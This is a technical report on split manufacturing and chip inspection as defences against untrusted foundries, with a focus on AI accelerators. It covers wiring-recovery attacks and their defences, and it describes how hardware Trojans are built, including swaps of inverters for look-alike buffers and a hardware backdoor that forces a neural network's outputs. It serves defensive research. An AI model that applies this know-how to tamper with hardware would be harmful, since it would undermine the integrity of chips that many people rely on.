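The trusted plant receives wafers that don't yet work as circuits, so it can't check them by running the chip's normal functions. *Detecting reliability attacks during split fabrication using test-only BEOL stack* (Vaidyanathan, Das and Pileggi, 2014) addresses the possibility that a foundry could make some transistors age too quickly, so that the chip passes its tests but fails in service.

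With partial funding from TIC, Carnegie Mellon University patented a way to look for changes that slow a gate. In *Testing integrated circuits during split fabrication*, the trusted plant chooses a few dies at random on each wafer and gives them different upper wiring, which joins the same gates into a circuit designed only for testing. This circuit puts every gate on a path whose delay is within 5 percent of the chip's longest, so a slow gate should cause a measurable timing error. In a normal design, at least 10 percent of the gates may sit on short paths where a speed test would miss such a change.

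Engineers can then stress the sacrificial dies until weak transistors fail. If they find anything unexpected, they hold the whole wafer for investigation. They generate the test wiring only after the unfinished wafers have left the advanced foundry, so an attacker there can't prepare for it.

Testing a sample of dies works well for detecting a change to a mask, because the foundry uses the same mask across the wafer. It works less well if an attacker can alter individual dies. Suppose a wafer holds 60 large dies, the attacker has altered six, and the trusted plant destroys five at random to test them. The chance of missing all six is about 58 percent, and the test uses up 8 percent of the wafer. A wafer with thousands of small dies could spare a much larger sample.

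### What the program built

Polla planned TIC as a four-year program, with 18 months to demonstrate the method at 130 nm, 15 months at an intermediate node and 15 months at 22 nm. The October solicitation (SAM Daily, 2011) kept the first and last nodes but allowed five years. As example targets for bidders, Polla suggested a circuit density above 50 percent in the first phase, above 90 percent in the second and 100 percent in the third, presumably compared with a chip made at a single plant.

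IARPA's public page for the program, *Trusted Integrated Chips*, gives no budget but lists seven prime contractors: Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Stanford, the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, Northrop Grumman, Raytheon Vision Systems and LGS Innovations. Sandia National Laboratories coordinated the work between the plants, and the teams shared wafers through DARPA's MOSIS service.

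GlobalFoundries made the transistors for the first chips, and IBM's Burlington plant added the wiring. Insights From Leading Edge's *IFTLE 167 IARPA Trusted Integrated Chips program (TIC); The Apple A7* (2013) reported that six teams had designed circuits for the shared wafers, and that each then added its own layer. Raytheon added an image sensor, Stanford a new kind of memory, and Northrop Grumman high-frequency radio circuits in indium phosphide. TIC was therefore partly a program for combining unusual materials with ordinary silicon, and much of what it built had little in common with a large processor.

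Carnegie Mellon made the closest comparison between split and ordinary manufacture. Its engineers had small 130 nm memory chips made both ways. For the split version, GlobalFoundries' Singapore plant made the transistors and Burlington added the upper wiring. The conventional version was made entirely in Singapore. In measurements on ten chips, the split version ran at the same clock speed as the conventional one, with 75 percent of the area and 88 percent of the power consumption. The savings came from a better memory design used only in the split version, so they don't show any benefit from splitting. A second Carnegie Mellon chip, a digital-to-analogue converter, performed the same either way to within measurement noise.

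Cornell tested a larger digital circuit, an asynchronous field-programmable gate array with 1.3 million transistors. An asynchronous chip has no central clock. Its parts signal each other when they finish a step, so wires that turn out somewhat slow usually delay the result without corrupting it. This makes it an easier test of split manufacturing than a clocked chip would be. The same design group later had a version made by split manufacturing at 65 nm.

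Perez and Pagliarini report that the gate array and the Carnegie Mellon work showed almost no faults and a performance loss of about 5 percent. They do not give a separate yield for the gate array. The abstract of the Carnegie Mellon paper on the compatibility rule, which SemiWiki reproduces, describes the loss of performance and area as negligible even with a cut after M1.

These results show that the two halves can work together, but they are much weaker evidence about yield, the share of dies that work, in mass production. Even if all ten chips in a test work, the true failure rate could be as high as 26 percent, because a process with that rate would produce ten good chips in a row about one time in 20.

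The most advanced demonstration was a 28 nm process that Samsung split between its plants in Austin and South Korea, according to Patnaik and colleagues. This was close to the program's 22 nm target. But Samsung owned both plants and could freely share process information between them, so the demonstration avoided one of the main obstacles to pairing a foreign foundry with a DoD supplier.

### Why no production line followed

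In July 2017, a working group of industry and government specialists reviewed split manufacturing for possible use in defence programs. NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017) concluded that the technique would not be practical in the near future. The group listed unsolved technical problems, including mask alignment, the lack of circuit blocks qualified for production, and the compatibility of materials, which can expand differently when heated or fail to stick together.

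All of these problems recur with each new pair of plants, because every combination is in effect a new manufacturing process. Someone has to develop it, test its reliability and build a library of blocks for it. An industry executive told the group that chip companies spend about $500 million a year developing blocks for TSMC's processes alone. The two foundries would also have to license some of their most sensitive information to each other, for a customer that buys very little.

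The group saw more promise in dividing work between two accredited plants, which could give defence customers specialised technologies that neither plant had alone. That would not give them access to a more advanced node.

When GlobalFoundries bought IBM's plants, the untrusted and trusted plants from the Carnegie Mellon experiment ended up in the same corporate group. Perez and Pagliarini thought the Common Platform, a technology once shared by IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries, could have helped split manufacturing spread. But the platform no longer existed by the time they wrote in 2020, and they found no path to adoption with industry support.

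Later work repeats the concerns about cost and yield. *LLE*, a 2023 proposal for a different protection method, still attributes poor yield to the difficulty of aligning the two halves. There is no public record of a production line that adopted the approach TIC set out to prove. DoD has since backed making whole chips in American commercial plants. Intel says one such program, for its 18A process, began in October 2021.

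Some companies and researchers moved the division to a later stage of manufacturing. Tezzaron's *can you trust your chips* advertises stacked chips whose layers come from untrusted plants, with final stacking at a trusted plant in Austin. Tezzaron argues that no single layer reveals the function of the whole. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* proposes leaving the die in one piece and adding gates that make the circuit give wrong answers unless each gate receives the correct constant signal, a 0 or a 1. A trusted packaging plant supplies those signals through the chip's external connections. The paper puts the cost of such a plant as low as $50 million, compared with more than $1 billion for a plant that adds wiring to wafers.

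### What an AI accelerator would require

A rough calculation shows why the original method fits accelerators badly. Suppose a compute die has 15 metal layers and a finest wiring pitch of 25 nm. These are round numbers for a 3 nm-class process, not the specifications of a particular product. Under Polla's rule of thumb, the intermediate layers have a pitch 1.5 times the finest, or about 38 nm. The upper layers range from twice the finest, 50 nm, to 2 micrometres.

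With a cut after M1, the trusted plant would have to add 14 layers, starting at a pitch between 25 and 38 nm. Conventional deep-ultraviolet lithography prints a pitch of roughly 80 nm in a single exposure. Anything much finer needs several exposures per layer or an extreme-ultraviolet machine. A trusted plant with that capability would already have much of the equipment of a leading-edge foundry, so DoD would have less reason to send the transistors elsewhere.

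Moving the cut up to M5 would keep most memory blocks intact, which matters because accelerators contain a lot of on-chip memory. The trusted plant would still have to add ten layers, the first of which could have a pitch of about 38 nm. An older plant could probably manage only the last few layers, where the pitch reaches hundreds of nanometres. With a cut that high, the advanced foundry would have nearly all the local connections between gates, because the top layers mainly carry power, clock signals and long links across the die.

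Larger dies would also have a lower yield. Rubin has about 260,000 times as many transistors as the Cornell gate array. If the trusted plant's extra steps caused one fatal defect for every 20 square centimetres of silicon, scattered at random, a test chip 5 millimetres square would fail about 1 percent of the time, and a compute die of 8 square centimetres about 33 percent of the time. Redundant circuits could rescue some of those dies, but an almost perfect yield on small test chips doesn't imply a similar yield on accelerators. The 5 percent loss of performance would be easier to accept, since a developer could make up for it with about 5 percent more chips.

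The newest processes, including Intel 18A, also put power wiring on the back of the wafer. The plant normally builds the transistors and the front wiring, bonds that side to a supporting wafer, turns the pair over, and removes most of the original silicon before adding the power wiring. This leaves two bad options for split manufacturing. The trusted plant could add the front wiring and then do the thinning and back wiring itself, which requires advanced equipment and very precise alignment. Or it could return the wafer to the advanced foundry for the back, which would expose the front wiring that the split was meant to hide from that foundry.

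A third possibility is for the trusted plant to add only the wiring on the back of the chip. The advanced foundry would still have all the signal connections, so this split would hide almost nothing about how the chip works. Polla hoped that split manufacturing would leave some malicious circuits without power, but a Trojan in an ordinary row of logic would probably draw power from the supply lines it shares with the gates beside it.

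Even successfully splitting the compute dies would leave the memory stacks and input-output dies in the same package unprotected, unless their makers split those too. Split manufacturing also assumes that the foundry can't get hold of a finished chip. That is plausible for a secret radar processor with a few trusted users, but accelerators are sold commercially. A state that controls or has infiltrated the foundry could buy one, strip it down layer by layer and study the complete wiring before the foundry makes the next batch.

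## Whether an untrusted foundry can work out the hidden wiring

Researchers can test how well split manufacturing hides a chip's wiring from the foundry. They take a circuit whose wiring they know, remove the upper layers, and count how many of the missing connections an attacker can restore from what remains. Published results range from less than 1 percent to 100 percent. Perez and Pagliarini, who compared the attacks and defences published up to 2020, concluded that the method's security was still under debate. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers test different circuits and make different assumptions about what the foundry knows.

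### What the foundry already has

A foundry has the layout of every layer it makes and knows the library of logic cells, which it often supplied. It can therefore easily list the gates and the connections below the cut. In what Perez and Pagliarini call threat model I, the foundry has only this information and must guess the rest of the wiring.

In threat model II, the foundry also has the complete netlist, perhaps from an insider at the design company. This removes the protection because the netlist includes the connections that the split was meant to hide. A thief with the netlist can use ordinary design software to produce a new layout without the original upper wiring. An insider who could leak the netlist could probably leak the full layout too.

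An attacker who wants to add a Trojan must still find the right gate in the layout. The netlist may show that a certain gate controls an encryption key, but the layout shows thousands of unlabelled gates. In 2013 Imeson and colleagues proposed a defence based on this problem, called k-security, in which the designer hides enough wiring that every gate looks the same as at least k − 1 others. With k = 48, an attacker who picks one of the lookalikes at random has about a 2 percent chance of hitting the target. But for c432, a test circuit of only 160 gates, reaching k = 48 meant moving all the wires above the cut and using 477 percent more wire.

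An attacker with a working chip can also test possible wiring against it. In *On the Effectiveness of the Satisfiability Attack on Split Manufactured Circuits*, Chen and Vemuri represented every possible missing connection as a switch with an unknown setting. They then used a solver, a program that searches for settings consistent with a set of logical rules, to find wiring that matched the real chip's responses. According to Perez and Pagliarini, the attack produced a logically correct circuit every time, including for b18, a test circuit of 94,249 gates. For some circuits, the recovered wiring differed from the original but performed the same function. The attack requires a working chip, which is difficult to get for a military part that never goes on sale.

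### How distance gives the wiring away

Design software tends to place connected cells close together, and the foundry can exploit this even without a netlist or a working chip. A proximity attack assumes that unconnected wire ends near each other are joined by the hidden wiring.

Suppose the cut severs four wires, each running from the output of one gate to the input of another. The foundry sees four loose outputs, labelled P to S, and four loose inputs, labelled 1 to 4. For each pairing of an output with an input, the table gives the distance in micrometres or the reason for ruling the connection out.

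| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output P | 5 | 4 | wrong direction | wrong direction |
| Output Q | 9 | loop | 4 | 7 |
| Output R | 11 | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Output S | load too heavy | 11 | 6 | 5 |

Without any hints, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the four outputs with the four inputs. The stub of wire left on P points towards only inputs 1 and 2, which leaves 12 pairings. Joining Q to input 2 would feed a gate's output back to its own input, which ordinary logic avoids, so 10 remain. S is too weak to drive the heavy load on input 1, which leaves 8.

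The attacker can then use distance to choose among the permitted pairings. Taking the outputs in order and joining each to its nearest permitted input gives P–2, Q–3, R–1 and S–4, with a total length of 24 micrometres. But joining P to 2 leaves R with 1, which is farther away. The shortest complete pairing is P–1, Q–3, R–2 and S–4, at 17 micrometres, and the next shortest is 21. If the software did keep the total length short, joining outputs one at a time gets two of the four wires right, while choosing the shortest complete pairing gets all four.

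Narrowing the choices is much less decisive for a large circuit. *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing* (Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues, 2018) considers a case with 500 cut wires, where the number of possible pairings has more than 1,100 digits. Even if the hints leave an average of only 1.4 candidates per wire, always including the right one, up to about 10⁷³ possible circuits remain.

### From small circuits to large ones

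Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri published the first proximity attack in 2013. They restored an average of 96 percent of the missing connections in a set of small test circuits, the largest with about 3,500 gates. The designs were divided into blocks with few wires between them, and the attack had to restore only those wires. Designers now often lay out all of a chip's gates together, without separate blocks, which gives an attacker many more unconnected wire ends to match.

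Wang and colleagues responded with a network-flow attack. It gives each possible connection a penalty that rises with its length, then searches for the complete set with the lowest total penalty, like the 17-micrometre pairing in the example, without exceeding the load each output can drive. According to Perez and Pagliarini, the attack restored 93 percent of the connections in a flat version of the 3,513-gate circuit c7552, compared with 42 percent for the original method. On b18, it restored 17 percent, compared with less than 1 percent.

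Machine learning made the attack faster and slightly more accurate. Li, Knechtel and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective*, trained a neural network on nine layouts whose full wiring they knew. For each loose input, they selected up to 31 candidate outputs. The network scored these candidates against one another using measurements such as distance, load and wire length, along with small greyscale images of the wiring around each loose end.

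On the circuits that both attacks finished, the neural network restored an average of 11 percent of the connections after a cut at M1 and 66 percent after a cut at M3. The older network-flow attack restored 9 and 59 percent. On b18 cut at M3, the neural network took less than eight minutes, while the network-flow attack had not finished when Li and colleagues stopped it after 100,000 seconds, or nearly 28 hours. But the neural network restored only 24 percent of b18's connections at M3 and 5 percent at M1.

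On superblue1, a much larger test circuit with about 847,000 gates, Magaña and colleagues listed candidate connections after a cut at M2. The lists included the right connection 82 percent of the time. Picking a single candidate from the lists worked less than 1 percent of the time, and their best method reached 5.5 percent. A later machine-learning attack by Zhang and colleagues restored 2 to 3 percent of the connections after cuts at M4 and M6.

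### Why the published results disagree

Results for the same small circuit, c7552, show how much depends on the set-up. None of the layouts below had any added protection.

| Attack on c7552 | Position of the cut | Connections restored | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proximity attack, separate blocks | not stated | 94% | Perez and Pagliarini |
| Original proximity attack, flat layout | not stated | 42% | Perez and Pagliarini |
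| Network flow | not stated | 93% | Perez and Pagliarini |
| Network flow | after M1 | 12% | Li and colleagues |
| Network flow | after M3 | 50% | Li and colleagues |
| Neural network | after M1 | 11% | Li and colleagues |
| Neural network | after M3 | 72% | Li and colleagues |
| Network flow | average of M3, M4 and M5 | 98% | Patnaik and colleagues |

The position of the cut explains much of the spread, but not all of it. A higher cut leaves fewer unconnected wires to match and more visible wire showing where they are likely to connect. But an average of 98 percent over three cuts requires at least 93 percent at each, and Li and colleagues restored only 50 percent after M3 with the same kind of attack, so the layouts or the ways of counting must differ.

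How successful an attack looks also depends on the measure. If an attack produces a list that contains the right answer 82 percent of the time, the attacker still has to pick that answer from the list. Even when a high share of the connections are correct, the circuit may not work. In the unprotected layouts that Patnaik and colleagues compared, an attacker restored 94 percent of the connections on average, but the reconstructed circuits still gave at least one wrong output bit on 65 percent of test inputs. A foundry that wants to sell working copies would need to fix the remaining errors, but one looking for a place to put a Trojan could ignore most of them.

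Perez and Pagliarini complain that the field has no shared set of test circuits or measures. Many studies used small circuits published for work on chip testing, and few involved making a chip. On the evidence so far, a low cut through a large, irregular circuit hides most of its wiring from an attacker who has only the lower layers. Cuts at M3 or above protect small circuits much less, and the results for large ones are too inconsistent to support a firm figure.

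### Moving cells and lifting wires

One obvious defence is to stop placing connected cells close together. Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Split Manufacturing*, measure how much distance reveals with a quantity from information theory called mutual information:

I(X; D) = H(X) − H(X | D)

X indicates whether two cells connect, and D is the distance between them. H(X) is the attacker's uncertainty about the connection before measuring the distance, and H(X | D) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. I(X; D) is the difference between the two. If it is zero, measuring the distance doesn't help the attacker work out which cells connect.

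Placing every cell at random cut this leakage by about 97 percent, but it lengthened the wires so much that overhead reached up to 600 percent in some cases. Sengupta and colleagues therefore tried milder methods. One assigns connected cells to different regions of the chip, and another groups cells of the same type, which seldom connect to each other. These milder versions still needed about 60 percent more area and 50 percent more power, and added up to 18 percent to signal delays.

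The protection also weakened as the cut moved to higher metal layers. With cells grouped by type, the network-flow attack restored 4 percent of c7552's connections after a cut at M1, 39 percent after M3 and 71 percent after M6. Wires still have to connect the cells however far apart they are, and with a higher cut the foundry makes more of that wiring. After a cut at M6, even random placement gave less protection than no defence.

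Designers can instead lift wires, routing them above the cut so that the foundry sees less of them. Lifted wires follow longer routes and crowd the upper layers. *Concerted Wire Lifting* limits this overhead by choosing which wires to lift, such as those that feed many gates, and by adding false connections beside some short ones. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* puts its average overhead on small circuits at 9 percent in area, 11 percent in power and 15 percent in delay. The network-flow attack restored none of the protected connections.

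Patnaik and colleagues went further in *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing* by giving the foundry a layout of the wrong circuit. Their software swaps connections at random, lays out the faulty design, and uses the upper wiring to correct the swaps. An attacker who relies on distance, direction and load is then led to the wrong connections. The attack restored none of the swapped connections in the small test circuits. The defense raised power by 11.5 percent and delay by 10 percent in those circuits, and power by 3.5 percent and delay by 2.7 percent in larger ones, with no increase in area.

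A foundry that knows about the scheme could search for implausibly long paths and discard them, so a score of zero against an attack that assumes the clues are accurate is less impressive than it looks. Patnaik and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave it as an open challenge. They have no comparable score for the larger circuits, because the attack they used there only lists candidates.

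Obfuscation hides what the cells are as well as how they connect. Designers can add dummy transistors, fill gaps with unused cells, or make different gates look alike until the upper wiring sets their functions. Otero and colleagues simulated two versions of this approach on a small adder circuit. One took 55 percent more area and ran 14 percent slower, and the other took 65 percent more area and ran 5 percent slower. In a processor with billions of transistors, that much overhead would be practical only for a few sensitive blocks.

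### Locking the lower layers with a key

These defences make known attacks less successful but come without a proof of security. *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing*, the 2019 proposal that also suggested adding the secret at the packaging stage, attempts one. In its version for split manufacturing, the added gates need constant signals, which together form a 128-bit key.

Small cells in the lowest layer provide the constants, and the upper wiring determines which constant reaches which gate. The foundry can see all the cells and locked gates but not the wires between them, because the designers place the constant cells at random and run each key wire entirely above the cut.

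The proof considers the five clues that the network-flow attack uses. Random placement removes distance as a clue, and lifting the whole wire removes direction. Load limits, timing and the ban on loops don't help either, because a constant cell does not switch and nothing drives it. An attacker who follows that strategy can only toss a coin for each bit. The chance of getting all 128 right is

(1/2)¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³⁹

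In experiments, the attack found the right value for about 51 percent of the locked gates after a cut at M4 and 54 percent after a cut at M6, close to chance. Even when the designers assumed that the attacker had already restored every ordinary wire, a million random guesses at the key never produced a correct circuit. For the larger test circuits, locking reduced the chip's area by 9 to 10 percent, because it also removes some of the original logic, but increased power use by 15 to 20 percent and delay by about 6 percent.

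The theorem covers one attack strategy. It would extend to every attack on the lower layers only if the design software left no other pattern linking the gates to their key values, which the proof does not establish. This is a concern because researchers have since trained neural networks that recover the keys of some other locking schemes from the structure of the surrounding circuit, without a working chip.

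The scheme also assumes that the plant adding the upper wiring and the chip's users are trustworthy, and that the foundry can't obtain a working chip to query. A secret radar processor might meet those conditions, but a processor that the foundry can buy does not. A stolen netlist containing the key values would also defeat the lock.

### What hidden wiring offers an AI accelerator

An accelerator is far larger than any of the test circuits, which should make its hidden wiring harder to work out. But much of a compute die is repeated structures, such as memory blocks and arrays of nearly identical units that multiply and add. Perez and Pagliarini note that a foundry can recognise regular structures such as memories from the lower layers alone, and that an attacker who reconstructs one copy of a repeated block may be able to fill in the others.

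Repetition could help an attacker even when the attack does poorly on each copy. If the software places every unit differently, the attack's mistakes will tend to vary between copies while the correct connection stays the same, so an attacker could compare thousands of copies and choose the most common connection. If the software places every unit identically, an attacker who works out one copy has worked out all of them. No study in this literature has tried to exploit repetition in an accelerator, but the low recovery rates for large irregular circuits are a poor guide to how well an accelerator's arrays would resist attack.

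Vendors also publish a lot about how these arrays work, and each generation reuses parts of the last. *A Modern Approach to IP Protection and Trojan Prevention* (Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues, 2019) describes a foundry that made the previous version of a chip, or bought one and reverse-engineered it. By comparing the two layouts, the foundry can concentrate on what has changed. A foundry that has made several generations of one company's accelerators would already know most of what it needs to work out the hidden wiring.

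An AI developer needs integrity more than secrecy. Hidden wiring protects integrity only if the attacker needs that wiring to find a target, and a useful target in an accelerator may be easy to find without it. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* describes an attack that adds two small circuits to a chip. One detects unusually high values from chosen neurons, and the other forces the model to give the attacker's preferred answer. The attacker also has to alter the model's weights for up to three neurons, so the foundry would need an accomplice or access to the model. Still, the circuits only have to read and change numbers as they leave the arithmetic units, which the foundry can see in the lower layers.

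Some tampering needs no added circuit. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) considers an attacker who replaces one standard cell with another from the same library. A single foundry employee with access to the production files could do this without the rest of the plant knowing. The paper also notes that a fully malicious foundry can alter the silicon almost arbitrarily, down to subtle changes in individual transistors. Split manufacturing leaves the advanced foundry with that control and hides only part of the wiring design from it.

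Recent proposals move the hidden wiring out of the die and into the package. *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (2025) says that splitting an ordinary flat chip can hide only its higher metal layers, whereas stacking lets designers send whole layers of a design to different foundries. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) proposes hiding the wiring in the interposer, the silicon base that carries and connects the dies. Each foundry would then know its own die but not how the dies are connected. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) also recommends putting security circuits in the interposer, to keep them physically separate from unvetted dies.

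Hiding the links between dies in an interposer suits an accelerator better than splitting the wiring inside the compute die, and a trusted plant could make the interposer with older 65 or 90 nm technology. Hiding the links would achieve little by itself, since anyone can guess that a compute die connects to its memory. The proposal's stronger protection comes from circuits in the interposer that inspect the traffic between dies and block access to forbidden memory. Williams and colleagues report that this slows a 64-core general-purpose processor by about 4 percent on average. An accelerator moves far more data between its dies, so that figure may not apply. These checks could stop a compromised compute die from reading another program's data, but they would not catch a wrong result from a tampered multiplier, which would look like ordinary traffic.

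## Checking chips instead of trusting the factory

Split manufacturing keeps part of a design from an untrusted foundry. A program can also have such a foundry make the whole chip from the full design, then check the delivered chips for changes. The contractor for the radar chip could then use any plant willing to take the order, even with no say in whom the plant employs. But the foundry would have the complete layout, so the contractor could not keep the design secret from it and would depend on tests to find tampering.

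DARPA funded an early version of this idea in the late 2000s. DARPA's *TRUST*, the agency's page on its TRUST in Integrated Circuits program, describes an effort to check military chips designed and made under untrusted conditions. The program accepted only techniques with measurable performance, and it judged each one by its probability of detecting a change to a chip and its probability of raising a false alarm on a good chip. Detecting any change counted, so inspectors didn't have to work out whether it was malicious.

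TRUST had three one-year phases. In each phase, contractors had to examine more transistors in less time, with a higher chance of detection and fewer false alarms. DARPA wanted methods that leave the chip intact, because destructive ones are slow and labour-intensive, according to Martz, Kallman and colleagues in *X-ray Nanoscope for Electronics Assurance*. IARPA's later RAVEN program (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics) focused on speed and aimed to image every layer of a 10 nm-class chip within weeks.

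The false-alarm rate matters because altered chips are probably rare. Suppose a test catches 90 percent of altered chips and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones, and a delivery of 100,000 chips includes 100 altered ones. The test flags 90 altered chips and 999 good ones. Only about 8 percent of the 1,089 flagged chips are altered, but somebody has to examine all of them.

The main methods compare roughly as follows.

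| Method | What it can find | Finest detail | Time | Chip usable afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional test | Wrong outputs | No image | Seconds | Yes |
| Power and emission measurements | Unusual electrical activity | The chip, or the area near a probe | Seconds to minutes | Yes |
| X-ray scan of the package | Extra dies, bad joints | About 1 micrometre | Minutes to hours | Usually |
| Electron microscope | Changed cells and wires | A few nanometres | A day or two per square millimetre, for one layer | No |
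| Synchrotron X-ray imaging | Wiring in three dimensions | 4 to 19 nm | Impractical for a whole large die | Not at the finest resolution |

### Tests that leave the chip intact

Quick functional tests miss dormant Trojans, and the laboratory methods that could find them take too much time, equipment and skill to use on every part, as *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) explains.

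Power measurements might fill part of the gap. Every gate draws a little current when it switches and leaks a little when idle, so extra gates change the chip's power use. Engineers run the same program on a known-good chip and a new one, record the current at very short intervals, and compare the records. They can also hold a small probe over part of the chip and compare the electromagnetic emissions from that area alone. Some laboratories currently use these measurements mainly to investigate parts they already suspect.

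A small Trojan is hard to detect in a large chip. A Trojan of 1,000 transistors would make up about three billionths of the 336 billion in a Rubin package. If the package drew 1,000 watts, spread evenly over its transistors, the Trojan would draw 3 microwatts. Power draw normally varies far more than that between two good chips. A Trojan is easier to detect with a local probe. It is also easier to detect in a smaller chip, so the method is more promising for a radar part than for an accelerator. But an attacker who swaps one logic cell for another may add no transistors.

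### Comparing a stripped chip with its layout

Electron microscopes can resolve details of a few nanometres, fine enough to see individual contacts. But electrons don't travel far into solid material, so to see the whole circuit, a laboratory has to strip the chip layer by layer, which destroys it, as the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* explains.

The best public test of this approach is a 2023 experiment in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, on four real chips made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm. A red team played the attacker by editing each chip's layout file in ten small places. This leaves the same kind of mismatch as tampering with the chip, without having to pay for tampered chips. Four of the differences were logic cells where the layout showed only filler, the blank cells that occupy unused space. The other six were cells of one type where the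 layout showed another. In total the red team altered 40 of 3.4 million cells.

A blue team then had to find the differences. It milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until the bottom layer was visible, photographed that layer in small tiles, and stitched the tiles together. Software matched the picture to the layout and cut out an image of every cell. It searched the filler cells for vias, which a blank cell shouldn't have, and compared every logic cell with a reference image of its supposed type.

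| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computer time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

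The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28 nm chip. Puschner and colleagues were optimistic about the result. They attributed part of the trouble to image quality, which a better microscope could improve, and to dust and debris, which obscured 161 cells.

Spending a few days to check a chip of a few square millimetres is reasonable, but the same method is much less practical for a compute die of 800 square millimetres. At the pace of the 28 nm experiment, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years, to photograph the bottom layer. Software with the same false-alarm rate per square millimetre would flag about 300,000 cells, and an analyst who spent one minute on each would need 5,000 hours. A laboratory could cut up the die and divide the pieces among many microscopes. But a 3 nm-class die also has much smaller features, which require smaller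 pixels, and halving the width of a pixel quadruples the number of pixels.

The experiment also covered only the cells. A Trojan made by rerouting wires higher in the chip wouldn't appear in pictures of the bottom layer, so a full inspection has to repeat the work for every layer of metal.

### Cells that look alike

Better software has since found the three changes that the blue team missed. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* reanalyses the same photographs using the positions of the vias in each cell. For each type of cell, the software overlays 50 examples and keeps the vias that appear in most of them, which removes random specks. It then checks whether each cell fits another type better than its labelled one.

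This method found all six replaced cells on every chip. False alarms among logic cells fell from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip and from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip. They rose from 11 to 16 on the 40 nm chip and from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, where bright specks in the photographs looked like vias.

However, the red team had chosen its cells at random. An attacker who knows how the inspection works would choose a replacement that looks the same as the original. To find out how often that is possible, the 2026 study measured the share of vias that coincide in pairs of cells that have the same width but do different jobs. All the vias coincided in five pairs in the 28 nm library, one pair each at 90 and 40 nm, and none at 65 nm.

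In four of the five perfectly matching pairs at 28 nm, an inverter looked the same as a buffer from the back of the chip. An inverter turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, while a buffer passes its input along unchanged, so swapping them reverses a signal without moving a wire.

Two such swaps in a 28 nm layout, or three in a 65 nm layout, were enough to break the security of Ibex, a small open-source processor core that normally stops ordinary programs from reading protected memory. The altered core treated every program as if it had the highest privilege. The researchers simulated these chips and didn't manufacture them. This Trojan is easy to notice once an ordinary program attempts something forbidden and succeeds. A version that waits for a trigger would be harder to notice but would need many more swaps.

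Designers can leave troublesome cells out of the library, which should have little effect on area or speed, according to the study. Laboratories could also use imaging that shows dopants, the impurities that set how silicon conducts, though doing this evenly over a whole die would be expensive. A contractor designing its own radar chip can exclude the cells with little penalty, but a buyer of finished accelerators has no say in which cells the vendor used.

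These experiments went no smaller than 28 nm, so they leave much smaller process nodes untested. A red-team exercise at 7 nm instead tested whether designers could leave an attacker no room for a Trojan. Four teams with 23 chip designers tried to close the weak spots in a set of layouts while three attackers looked for new ones. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* reports that even the highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses. The exercise ended before manufacture, so it doesn't show whether a microscope would have caught the Trojans.

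### X-rays and the size of the sample

X-rays pass through chips, so they could in principle show the wiring of a working one. In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022) claim that no trade secret or hardware Trojan can hide from laminography, an X-ray technique they helped develop. Their earlier technique, a form of computed tomography, produced a detailed 3D image of the wiring in part of a 22 nm Intel processor.

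An ordinary X-ray scanner could find an extra die hidden in a chip package, but probably not a rerouted wire in the interposer. *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) compares scans of an Nvidia P100, an older data-centre GPU in TSMC's CoWoS packaging, at resolutions of 1.28 and 0.7 micrometres. The 0.7-micrometre scan showed noticeably more detail, but the interposer's fine wiring remained unclear, and large, dense solder bumps distorted the image around them.

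Seeing the circuits themselves takes a different method, called ptychography, because no X-ray lens can focus finely enough. Researchers move the sample through the beam in tiny overlapping steps and record how it scatters the X-rays at each step. A computer then reconstructs the image. The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland reached a resolution of 15 nm this way in 2017 but made little progress for years, until its researchers realised that the beam was wobbling. To avoid the resulting blur, they replaced each long exposure with many short ones, sorted these by beam position and added up the matching ones. That brought the resolution to 4 nm on a piece of a commercial 7 nm-generation chip.

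The record image was of a piece of chip less than 5 micrometres across, which the researchers had cut out with an ion beam. It therefore doesn't show that anyone can inspect a chip at 4 nm resolution and then use it.

Imaging a whole die this way would take far too long. The instrument measured about 14,000 resolution elements per second, or about 0.0009 cubic micrometres per second if each element is a cube 4 nm wide. The circuits on a die of 800 square millimetres, if they were 5 micrometres thick, would fill 4 billion cubic micrometres and take about 140,000 years to scan. A resolution of 19 nm would require about a hundredth as many elements, but at the same rate the scan would still take more than 1,000 years. Brighter X-ray sources will help, but scanning would have to become enormously faster before anyone could image large dies in full. For now, X-rays at this resolution suit close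 inspection of a few suspicious spots.

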